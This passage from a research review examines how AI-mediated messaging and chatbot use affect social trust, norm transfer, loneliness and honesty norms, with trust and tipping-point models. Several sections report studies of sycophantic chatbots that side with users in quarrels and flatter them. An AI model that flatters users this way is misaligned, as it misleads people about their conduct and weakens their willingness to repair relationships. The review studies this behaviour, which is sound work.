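Political argument is a harder test than friendly chat. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, paired Americans who disagreed about gun control. In half of the conversations, one person had an assistant running GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. At regular intervals, it offered three alternatives to the message that person was about to send. One restated the other side's point, one acknowledged that it was reasonable to hold a different view, and one was more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. People accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

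A total of 1,574 people took part. Among those who stayed long enough for at least one suggestion, people whose partner had the assistant rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling heard and respected. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect their political opponents in general, rising to about 6 points in the longest conversations. The people using the assistant did not find the conversation better, but they too became more respectful of opponents. Neither side changed its views on guns any more than people did in conversations without the assistant, so the assistant does not seem to have worked by persuading anyone.

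These effects are modest but similar to those of programmes led by trained people, which are much harder to offer to millions. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no remaining effect. Such fading is common after a single brief encounter with the other side, and regular use might do more.

Restating someone's argument makes them feel heard because it normally requires listening to them. If an assistant does the restating, a person can send an accurate summary of a message they have barely read. Recipients who know this may stop feeling heard, for the same reason that they discount an AI-written apology. In the experiment, though, people had to choose what to send, and their own respect for opponents increased, which suggests that the exercise meant something to them.

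### An AI mediator for group decisions

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a whole group. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. Participants write down their opinions on an issue. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. The participants criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it.

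The researchers tested the system in 2023 with 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that the AI's statements took account of dissenting opinions instead of just siding with the majority. That share is modestly above the 50% expected if the statements were equally good. But even matching a human mediator would be useful, since AI can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, far more than a human could.

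A statement that everyone accepts is not evidence that they trust one another. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues define common ground as whatever participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. This can be enough for neighbours to settle a parking policy, though they may still think badly of each other.

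Critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Volpe also argues that a system built to maximise consensus may interfere with people's freedom to work out their own positions together. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of target, training data and method of combining opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Human mediators bring assumptions too, but one system used across a country would apply the same ones everywhere.

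People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, so experience might reassure some of them. But if sceptics stay away, an AI mediator will find common ground only among the people who take part.

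*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, which is that participants in AI-mediated discussions still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would allow far more views to enter a discussion. But people would no longer read what their opponents think, and much of the benefit to trust may come from doing so. And if a representative agreed to something its owner would have rejected, the other participants could not be sure that the agreement bound anyone.

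### What makes an intermediary helpful or harmful

Whose goals an intermediary serves matters more than how much it writes. The Habermas Machine drafts the entire statement, but its success depends on whether people on all sides endorse the result. The program in the die-roll task served only the person instructing it. Argyle and colleagues' assistant also worked for one person, but towards a goal the other person would welcome. A good test of an intermediary is whether the other party would object if they saw its instructions. Most people would accept "make this more polite" but object to "get the deposit and don't mention the damp".

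People may not always be better off knowing an AI's role. Suggested replies had benefits when recipients could not identify them, and those benefits might shrink if every suggested reply were labeled. Labeling bots helped in Jiang and colleagues' game because selectors saw the result of their choice each round and could correct their initial prejudice. Customers who often deal with the same company's agent can learn this way, but someone who receives a single apology cannot. Disclosure is easier for a group mediator, because participants know its role from the start and can judge its draft for themselves.

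Keeping a person answerable matters most when an intermediary can act against someone's interests. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know what the machine will do, and always letting people do the task themselves if they choose. In their experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future. They also point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. For example, a landlord's instruction to hide the damp might be saved.

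Records help less when the instruction was only "get the best price". The simplest remedy then would be to hold owners responsible for what their agents do, however vague the instructions, as many places hold dog owners responsible for bites. Victims would not have to prove what the owner intended, and witnesses would have less excuse for ignoring the harm. None of these experiments tested such a rule. It could also be unfair to people whose agents go wrong in ways they could not have foreseen, so the companies that make the agents may have to share the responsibility.

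## How talking to AI may change the way people treat each other

Conversations with a chatbot, such as asking it for a recipe or complaining to it about a sister, could affect social trust even though they are not AI-mediated communication. People learn how to treat each other largely by dealing with each other, and they now spend some of that time talking to a machine that rarely objects to anything.

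### How people acquire norms

A child learns to say thank you by copying adults and being corrected when she forgets. She also learns from how other people react to her. If she grabs a friend's toy, the friend cries or goes home, and she has to put things right or play alone. Adults keep learning in the same ways. Someone who snaps at a colleague gets a cold reply, and the colleague may be less willing to help next time.

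A chatbot gives people new language to copy, but it seldom corrects their manners and almost never ends the conversation. This could weaken norms if people bring habits from talking to chatbots into conversations with each other, if they ask each other for less, or if they start to sound the same.

### Do habits carry over from chatbots to people?

Researchers have long known that people bring their manners to machines, for instance by being polite to a computer. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose that habits formed with machines can also carry over to people, which they call norm leakage. A chatbot answers a curt command as readily as a courteous request, so users drop the greetings and thanks. With repetition, curtness becomes a habit that they bring to conversations with people. The idea draws on research into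 other habits, such as the finding that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. Such transfer is more likely between similar situations, and talking to a chatbot increasingly resembles talking to a person.

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiments. Participants worked with a partner for two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a photo. The partner was always GPT-4, but half the participants believed it was a person. Everyone then rated a caption ("Im bearly full!") that they believed another participant had written. Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated it lower, by 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.21 to 0.24 in the second. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the AI group would give the lower rating about 57% of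 the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Participants were also more demanding towards the AI, by about half a standard deviation, but they were no less polite to it, which weakens an explanation based on manners. The experiments had no group that worked alone, so they can't show whether talking to an AI made people harsher or talking to "Alex" made them kinder. Participants rated Taylor's caption straight afterwards, so the effect could be a passing mood.

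*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 Americans that measured behaviour rather than ratings. Participants played ten rounds of a game in which each player gains by cheating the other, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Their partner was a simple program, but the researchers told some participants it was a bot and others it was a person. Participants then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who was a person.

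The table converts the main estimates from the first experiment into percentages. It shows how often a participant would cooperate with the new partner after playing different first partners, assuming the participant would cooperate half the time after playing a "person" who chose at random. The figures are approximate and leave out changes from round to round.

| First partner's strategy | Described as a person | Described as a bot |
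|---|---|---|
| Chose at random | 50% | 32% |
| Always cooperated | 65% | 47% |
| Tit for tat (copied the participant's last move) | 76% | 60% |

Believing that their first partner was a bot made people cooperate less with the next human, however the bot had behaved. But people cooperated more after a bot that played tit for tat than after an erratic partner they believed was human. So an AI system that rewards fair treatment and doesn't tolerate exploitation might do less harm than one that puts up with everything. However, these programs could not talk, and a two-button game is very different from a conversation.

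Gu and colleagues cite two further experiments. In one, people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish an unrelated human wrongdoer. This matters because norms depend on bystanders who are willing to punish. In the other, AI agents that displayed emotions made people and machines seem more alike, so participants saw real people as less human and became more tolerant of seeing them mistreated.

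All of this is evidence that a brief encounter with a machine can affect the next encounter with a person. The much stronger hypothesis is that thousands of encounters add up to a lasting change in manners. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how long the effect lasts or how large it is in the real world. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, a more sceptical paper, says it is unclear whether people's behaviour towards AI assistants affects how they treat others.

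There is some evidence that habits formed around AI can last, though the habit studied was arguably a good one. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes research at Washington University using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Participants who thought their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, at their own expense, and kept doing so after the AI was gone.

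### Flattering chatbots and the repair of quarrels

People also take their quarrels to chatbots, and chatbots tend to agree with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them more than it should. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had ruled that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

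Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments comparing people who received a flattering reply about a quarrel to people who received a disapproving one. Two used imaginary quarrels. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
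| Imaginary quarrel, reply attributed to AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The last row is the best guide to ordinary life, and it shows the smallest effect on repair, about half a point on a seven-point scale. People know more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does, which may make them harder to sway. But the effect also appeared in their messages to the other person. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

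Flattery did as much damage when participants believed it came from a person. A loyal friend who says you did nothing wrong could therefore have the same effect, but chatbots flatter more often than people do and are available at any hour.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so some of the gap may be due to criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the flattering version did not lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism accounted for a good part of Cheng and colleagues' result, though blaming someone less is not the same as being ready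 to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also noticed that people often read neutral replies as approval. If so, a neutral chatbot may be little better than a flattering one for someone in the wrong.

In the longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either using no chatbot for the study or having regular conversations about personal problems with one that was flattering, neutral or challenging. Those with the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, and the more this gap narrowed, the less satisfying they found those people. The study used GPT-4o, which is several generations old, and three weeks is too short to show whether dissatisfied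 people eventually see less of their friends.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a person

Even a perfectly polite chatbot could weaken trust if people ask it for help instead of each other. Someone who doesn't ask a neighbour for help because they expect a brusque answer never learns that the neighbour would have been glad to help. Asking for small favours corrects this kind of mistake, and chatbots make many of those favours unnecessary.

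In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people lose access to chatbots. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to have a browser extension block 36 AI services for either 14 days or one day. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

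Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect was small, but it was still present two weeks after people got their chatbots back (0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who answered the follow-up survey). The 14-day group also reported more in-person contact and more support from others. The result for time spent socialising is less clear. The average difference over the fortnight could be chance, but the gap between the groups widened significantly over that time. Time spent working did not change detectably, so the social gains do not seem to have come with longer working hours.

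Participants' accounts partly support the idea that AI had been replacing people. About 8% of the 14-day group's comments mentioned asking people for something, such as a recipe, that they would otherwise have asked an AI for. Others mentioned having fewer distractions, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives. Loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but the fall did not depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT.

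Participants knew they were taking two weeks off AI, so those who expected the break to help may have reported feeling better for that reason. A larger share of people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), although the estimates were similar when Zhao and colleagues corrected for this. The larger gap in the evidence is that the experiment didn't measure trust. Participants mentioned turning to friends, relatives and colleagues, and more contact with them may make someone less lonely without changing what that person expects of strangers.

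### The survey of teammates

AI gives people a good reason to work without their colleagues. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals who used AI to develop product ideas did as well as teams without it.

In October 2026, the Harvard Business Review published Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues' survey of more than a thousand desk workers. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that trust and coordination were at least 20% lower where people turned to AI instead of their teammates. *AI at Work* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, 83% said AI takes a teammate's place when they need quick information, and 49% said teammates asked AI first and so came to them less often.

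Werdmuller writes as if asking AI causes the drop, which a survey can't establish. People who already distrust their colleagues have more reason to ask a chatbot. Something else, such as remote work or a bad manager, could also cause both the distrust and the reliance on AI. Suppose that 100 people work in friendly teams and rate their trust in colleagues at 8 out of 10, while another 100 work in unfriendly teams and rate it at 4. AI has no effect on anyone's trust, but 20 people in the friendly teams rely on it, compared with 60 in the unfriendly ones. The average rating is then 5 among those who rely on AI and 6.7 among the rest. In a survey, trust would be 25% lower among the AI users, even though the difference came entirely from the teams.

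The deactivation experiment makes a causal effect more plausible, because random assignment rules out explanations of this kind and participants ended up with more human contact. A similar experiment within companies, which blocked AI for some teams and asked about trust before and after, could show whether AI use affects trust.

### When everyone sounds the same

Unscripted speech is better evidence than web pages of whether people have picked up words typical of chatbots. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) reports finding ChatGPT's vocabulary in a collection of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Because the speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, the researchers also collected 1.4 million podcast episodes and kept only those with spontaneous conversation. Communications of the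 ACM reports that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became more common after ChatGPT's release, even on religious podcasts. People are copying words from a machine that they used to copy from each other.

Changes in how people express politeness or disagreement could matter more than saying "delve" more often, which doesn't make anyone less honest. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a review by Yalda Daryani and colleagues, who argue that AI drafting makes people express politeness and disagreement in more similar ways, and that models favour the manners of Western, educated and well-off people. The review is an opinion piece based on other studies, so it argues that the risk exists but doesn't measure how much more similar people have become.

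Whether any of this makes people harder to trust is mostly conjecture, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Style helps people recognise those they know. If your brother texts to ask for money and the message doesn't sound like him, you ring him to check. You lose that warning if he has a chatbot word all his messages. With strangers, style is one of the few things a reader can judge by, and AI already makes writers seem more alike in confidence and friendliness. People who pick up a chatbot's phrases may also be suspected of using one, as were Airbnb hosts who happened to write in lists.

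People have long trusted messages written in standard phrases. Few people distrust a solicitor because her letters read like other solicitors' letters. A common style can also hide signs of class or poor schooling that readers would hold against an honest writer. Uniformity is likely to do the most harm in messages between people who know each other well, because the reader expects the writer's own voice.

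### Could AI improve people's manners?

If people pick up words like "delve" from chatbots, they might also pick up polite phrases like "that's a fair point". An article in Communications of the ACM suggests that AI could train people to communicate more clearly and politely. Limited evidence supports this. In Harrell and Traeger's study, people who had interacted with tit-for-tat programs cooperated more with the next human than people who had interacted with programs that acted at random. The assistant that reworded arguments about gun control made its users more respectful of their opponents, though the effect disappeared within three months. Even Cheng and colleagues' results are partly hopeful, since more people may apologise if a chatbot tells them they were wrong.

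People tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research also rated flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings will therefore tend to produce flattering models unless it deliberately corrects for this. Gu and colleagues recommend models that stay calm and respectful but push back when users are demeaning, though they say experiments are still needed to show whether this would help.

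Rehearsal may be the most promising use of AI, because a chatbot doesn't take offence. Someone who dreads asking for a pay rise can try five openings and make the clumsy attempts in private. Gallo (2026), in *How AI Damages Work Relationships*, counts coaching for difficult conversations among AI's helpful uses, but warns that people who hand too much of their working relationships to AI may become worse at resolving conflict. The benefit of rehearsal depends largely on whether the chatbot objects as a real manager would or praises every attempt. Researchers testing whether rehearsal works would need to ask the manager, since constant praise may leave a user more confident but no better prepared.

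## How norms of honesty and trust reach a tipping point

Many of the effects researchers have measured are small, such as a reader sending a stranger a penny or two more or rating a caption slightly lower. But small changes in behaviour can sometimes produce a large change in a norm. People may go on trusting strangers' messages while deception slowly increases, then suddenly stop, because trusting is worthwhile only while enough of the messages are honest.

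### When it pays to trust a message

Suppose a stranger offers to sell you a bicycle, and you can either act on the message or ignore it. Acting on it gains you *b* if it is honest and loses you *l* if it isn't. Ignoring it gains and loses nothing. If a share *h* of such messages are honest, acting on one is worth on average:

*hb* − (1 − *h*)*l*

This is positive only if *h* is greater than *l*/(*b* + *l*). Losing a deposit usually hurts more than missing a bargain, so let *b* be 1 and *l* be 4. The threshold is then 0.8.

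Suppose acting on an honest message gains you 1 and acting on a deceptive one loses you 4. If you receive 90 honest messages and 10 deceptive ones, the honest share is 0.9 and acting on a message gains you 0.5 on average, so you trust them all. If the same deceivers use a chatbot to send 30 messages instead of 10, the honest share falls to 0.75 and acting on a message loses you 0.25 on average, so you ignore them all. The honest senders can no longer reach you, even though they haven't changed and nobody new has started lying. One extra deceptive message is enough to cause this switch. With 22, the honest share is 0.804 and acting on a message still gains you slightly on average, but with 23 the share is 0.796 and you lose slightly.

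The share of messages that must be sincere for trust to be worthwhile depends on what is at stake. If being taken in by an insincere thank-you note hurts half as much as a sincere one pleases, trusting such notes is worthwhile as long as more than a third are sincere. The same rise in deception could therefore end trust in requests for money while leaving trust in kind words intact.

### Checking instead of refusing

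A buyer can often check an offer before accepting it, for instance by asking for a video call. Suppose that a check lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.5 and always reveals the truth, and that the buyer acts only on messages that pass. The table shows the buyer's payoff per message for each choice.

| Honest share | Trust | Check | Ignore | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | Trust |
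| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | Check |
| 0.40 | −2.00 | −0.10 | 0 | Ignore |

When the share of honest messages is 0.9, you still trust them without checking, because the effort of checking outweighs the losses it would prevent. At 0.75, easy verification keeps trust from collapsing, because you check messages instead of refusing them, and all 90 honest senders still get through. You are still worse off than before, since the 120 messages are worth only 30 to you in total, compared with 50 for the original 100.

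If a check costs 0.5, checking is the best choice when the honest share is between 0.5 and 0.875. If it costs 0.1, that range widens to between 0.1 and 0.975. If it costs 0.8 or more, checking is never the best choice and the sudden collapse returns. AI could lower the cost by looking up a seller's history in seconds, or raise it by imitating a voice on the phone.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

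In the bicycle example, trusting a message means acting on it without checking. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust similarly, as a decision to monitor someone less. It criticizes measures such as the amount sent in a trust game because these treat cooperation, which trust may cause, as trust itself.

In their model, pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, for 50 rounds on average, and must give up some of their payoff to find out what their partner did. A trusting player starts by checking every round and copying the partner's last move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the uncooperative ones by more than a set margin (three in the main simulations), the player cooperates without looking and checks only one round in four, at random. If a check reveals cheating, the player permanently goes back to checking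 every round.

Trusting players check about 15 times in 50 rounds instead of every round. This exposes them to exploiters who behave well until they have won trust and then always cheat. An exploiter gets away with about four rounds of cheating when players check one round in four, and about 21 when they check one round in 25.

Perret and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied those who earned more. Trusting players remained common across a wide range of checking costs, even when exploiters were present. Trusting players increased cooperation most in games where cheating was very tempting, but when checks were expensive, players who always cheated became the most common type.

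Trust also helped players survive honest mistakes. When two players check every round and retaliate, one slip can start a long feud, whereas a trusting player often doesn't notice the slip. Constant vigilance may have a similar drawback for readers, because someone who runs every letter through an AI detector will eventually accuse an honest writer.

Rare checking indicates trust only when people still act on what they read. If checking takes too much time or effort, people stop doing it and may ignore the messages altogether. The model also concerns pairs who deal with each other many times, but a reader who gets one message from a stranger has to rely on experience of strangers in general.

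### Why honesty can rise and fall in cycles

Deceivers also respond to readers. When everyone trusts, lying works and becomes more common. In the bicycle example, readers start checking once more than 12.5% of messages are deceptive. Lies then stop working, so deceivers give up. Once nearly all messages are honest again, checking seems a waste of effort, so readers check less and lying works again. Because both sides react to what happened recently, each tends to overshoot.

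If a check takes 0.1 units of effort instead of 0.5, readers start checking when only 2.5% of messages are deceptive. Easier checks therefore protect the readers who make them and also keep deception rarer.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) found cycles like these in a model of AI users and developers. Users choose whether to adopt a system and how often to check that it is safe. In one set of simulations, a safe system was worth 4 to a user and cost its developer an extra 0.5 to make, while the penalty for an unsafe one was only 0.1. Developers therefore had little reason to build safe systems unless users checked.

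- When checks were cheap, developers soon all built safe systems.
- When a check cost 0.5, users relaxed, developers cut corners, users became vigilant again, and the cycle repeated.
- When a check cost 1, users at first adopted systems without checking. Developers took advantage of this, and adoption collapsed and stayed low.

The point at which cooperation collapsed depended on how the simulated users and developers learned. When they learned by trial and error instead of copying others, enough users kept checking occasionally at a cost of 1 to keep developers honest, and cooperation weakened only at higher costs. Bashir and colleagues also found that safe, widely used systems are stable if penalties for unsafe ones exceed the extra cost of safety.

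A channel full of anonymous messages may collapse more easily than a market for AI systems, because a dishonest stranger can disappear and write again under another name, while developers stay in business and can win users back.

### Why trust may not return with the old conditions

Cycles can repeat only if readers notice when honesty returns, which they cannot do if they ignore every message. Suppose that nobody can check the bicycle offers, and that 60 of the 90 honest sellers leave because they get no replies. Even if the deceivers go back to sending 10 messages, the honest share is only 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Ten deceptive messages did not prevent trust when there were 90 honest sellers, but they do when there are 30. Neither buyers nor honest sellers have a reason to come back until the other group does. Something similar seems to have happened to telephone calls from unknown numbers,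 which many people no longer answer.

Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* uses the term for norms that lag behind people's attitudes, and notes that it is hard to tell from outside whether a norm still reflects what people want. Distrust can also lag, as when people keep avoiding strangers who have become honest.

Perret and colleagues' model can't show how trust recovers, because players who lose it never regain it. They suggest that letting players rebuild trust could increase cooperation in the long run but would also give exploiters another chance. But exploiters would first have to behave well for a long time, which might make exploitation unprofitable.

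Young's examples of norms that gave way suddenly include foot binding, which lasted for many centuries in China and disappeared almost entirely within a generation. He also argues that norms make people behave more alike than they otherwise would. If so, an outsider who sees nearly everyone following a norm can't tell how many would rather not follow it, or how close the norm is to giving way.

### How many people it takes to change a convention

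A tipping point is the share of people breaking or following a norm beyond which the rest change their behaviour too. Historians can describe past tipping points, but only experiments can vary that share while keeping everything else the same.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

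In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and on average only 6% of the other participants used the new name at the end. In the other five they made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other participants in each group adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A quarter of the group could change the name used by the other three-quarters because the confederates always used the new name, while everyone else adapted. Participants mostly chose the name that would have worked best in their last dozen or so encounters. Occasionally, someone met several confederates in quick succession and switched, which made the new name more common for the next person. When there were too few confederates, the people who had switched kept meeting others who used the old name, so they switched back.

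### When a group fails to drop an unwanted norm

People often care which norm their group follows. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied this with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, random pairs chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one student after another began to earn more from green, until they all did. Students whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which was highest for those who switched before most of the group.

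Andreoni and colleagues calculated the share of the group that had to switch before the rest had a reason to follow:

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (benefit ÷ penalty)

The benefit is the extra money from choosing the better colour, and the penalty is the largest possible charge for a mismatch. The threshold is 43% when the benefit is 14% of the penalty, and falls to 30% when the benefit is 40% of the penalty.

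| What the researchers changed | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of which colour students preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others were choosing | 43% | 1 of 6 |

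Their model predicted that groups would switch if the threshold was below about 35%. It correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows and for all of Centola and colleagues' groups.

When students could set the penalty, they raised it over time, especially after losing money on a mismatch. This sustained a norm that was costing them all money. Faster news about others' choices discouraged people from switching first, because it showed that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue. The poll helped because it revealed what people wanted rather than what they were doing.

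A norm against using AI for routine emails could persist in the same way if everyone in an office is happy to receive AI-drafted emails but hides their own use because they think their colleagues would object. A show of hands could quickly end such a norm by revealing that nobody objects. Honesty is a harder case because each person may gain by breaking the norm while hoping that everyone else keeps it.

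### How seeing violations weakens a norm

In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (2022), Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues tested a norm that people have a selfish reason to break. In each of 20 rounds, 842 students had $10 for themselves and $10 for a charity they had chosen. They could give the charity some of their money, take some of its money, or do neither. Nobody could punish them, and their choices didn't affect anyone else in the group. Other students who rated these options agreed that taking was the least appropriate, yet more than two-fifths of participants took money in the first round.

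Students who never saw what others did hardly changed their behaviour. Those who saw the choices of one or three others took more, and the charities ended up with about 20% less. For every extra dollar that the others took, participants gave 24 cents less in the next round, but they did not detectably give more when the others gave money.

A very slight connection between participants mostly stopped this decline. Some students also saw whether the others had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. These students gave 12 cents less for every dollar the others took but 20 cents more for every dollar the others gave, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers acknowledge that they had no group that saw equally irrelevant but random information, so they can't be certain that a feeling of similarity was the cause.

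In Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues' *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (2025), 7,033 Americans moved a circle through a Y-shaped maze. The rule was to take the branch that paid 50 cents, although the other paid a dollar and breaking the rule hurt nobody. Everyone first watched seven earlier participants. If all seven had obeyed, 60.2% of participants obeyed too, compared with 54.5% if one of the seven had broken the rule. Participants were grouped by how they saw the colours of a dress in a photo, and the effect of seeing a rule-breaker did not detectably depend on whether that person was from their own group.

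A single violation therefore does some damage, but most people still follow a pointless rule even when it leaves them worse off. This fits Kelly and Davis's view that people follow some norms because they have internalised them. The researchers suggest that similarity between people may work by strengthening the influence of good examples, since it doesn't seem to weaken that of bad ones.

Honest writing is hard to notice because a letter written unaided looks like any other letter. But when a politician or professor is caught passing off a chatbot's words, it makes the news. If people hear mainly about violations by strangers, they are in much the same position as the students who copied only the takers. Secrecy partly offsets this, because people can't copy AI use they never hear about.

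### From laboratory groups to whole societies

None of these percentages measures how much secret AI use a society can tolerate. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) report in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* that estimates of the tipping point from theoretical models range from 3% to 40%. They also warn that experiments on norms tend to be short and use small groups, and that most tipping models concern conventions such as names, where people only need to know what others do. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal. People with longer memories are harder to convert in their model, and real norms usually have longer histories than a naming game.

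The 25% is therefore not comparable with YouGov's finding that 17% of American adults use AI to write at least weekly. Most of those people are not breaking a rule they recognise and, unlike the confederates, they aren't campaigning for a new one.

The effect of an intervention also depends on who is in the population. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) describes a model in which the same intervention can tip a norm, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on what people care about and how much of a burden the new behaviour is for them. A campaign for honest disclosure of AI use could presumably have any of these effects.

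Participants in Centola's and Andreoni's experiments also met each other at random, whereas people mostly deal with those around them. Young notes that communities that seldom interact can settle on different norms even when they are otherwise alike. Honesty about authorship could disappear from dating profiles but survive in letters between friends, and a national average would not show the difference. The idea that thresholds depend on benefits and penalties probably applies outside the experiments better than any particular threshold does, because it follows from the incentives and does not rely on the size of the group.

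### False beliefs about how much others use AI

People respond to what they believe others do, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of representative samples of 477 people in Britain and 765 in the United States about tools that alter text, voice or video. On a scale from 0 to 100, one group of Americans rated their own likelihood of using such tools at 40, and another group rated other people's at 71. No one answered both questions, so the gap did not come from participants comparing themselves directly with others.

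People also expected a tool's acceptability to affect other people's use less than their own. When they rated a tool 10 points more acceptable, they were about 8 points more likely to expect to use it themselves, but only about 3 points more likely to expect others to. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people think they will use these tools responsibly and others won't.

People cannot, on average, be much less likely to use AI than the average person, so their ratings of either themselves or others must be wrong. They may overestimate others' use or not admit to their own. The double standard that Setionago described in 2026 is consistent with this. However, Zhu and Molnar's participants thought that people close to them used AI for messages less than they themselves did. One explanation is that people suspect strangers, but not friends, of using AI. If so, overestimating others' use would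 do the most harm to trust between strangers.

Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, provide a formula that helps show how such a mistake can move a norm. In their model, people weigh what they gain from an action against the discomfort of departing from their own standards, from what others do, from what others approve of and from what authorities prescribe. Suppose that only a person's own standard *y* and their belief about others *z* matter, and matter equally. If *x* is the share of a personal letter that the person lets AI write, they choose the *x* that maximises:

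−(*x* − *y*)² − (*x* − *z*)²

Suppose people let AI write a share of each letter that is halfway between the share they think is right and the share they believe others use. If everyone thinks 20% is right and knows what others do, they all stay at 20%. But if everyone overestimates others' use by 30 percentage points, they believe others are at 50% and move to 35%. They then believe others are at 65% and move to 42.5%. Use settles at 50%, with everyone believing it is 80%, although nobody has changed their mind about what is right.

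If people could see what others really did, the mistake would disappear and use would drift back to 20%. But secret use prevents this correction. Publishing accurate figures might help, as the poll did in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, but if most people turned out to approve of AI-written letters, the figures would speed up the change.

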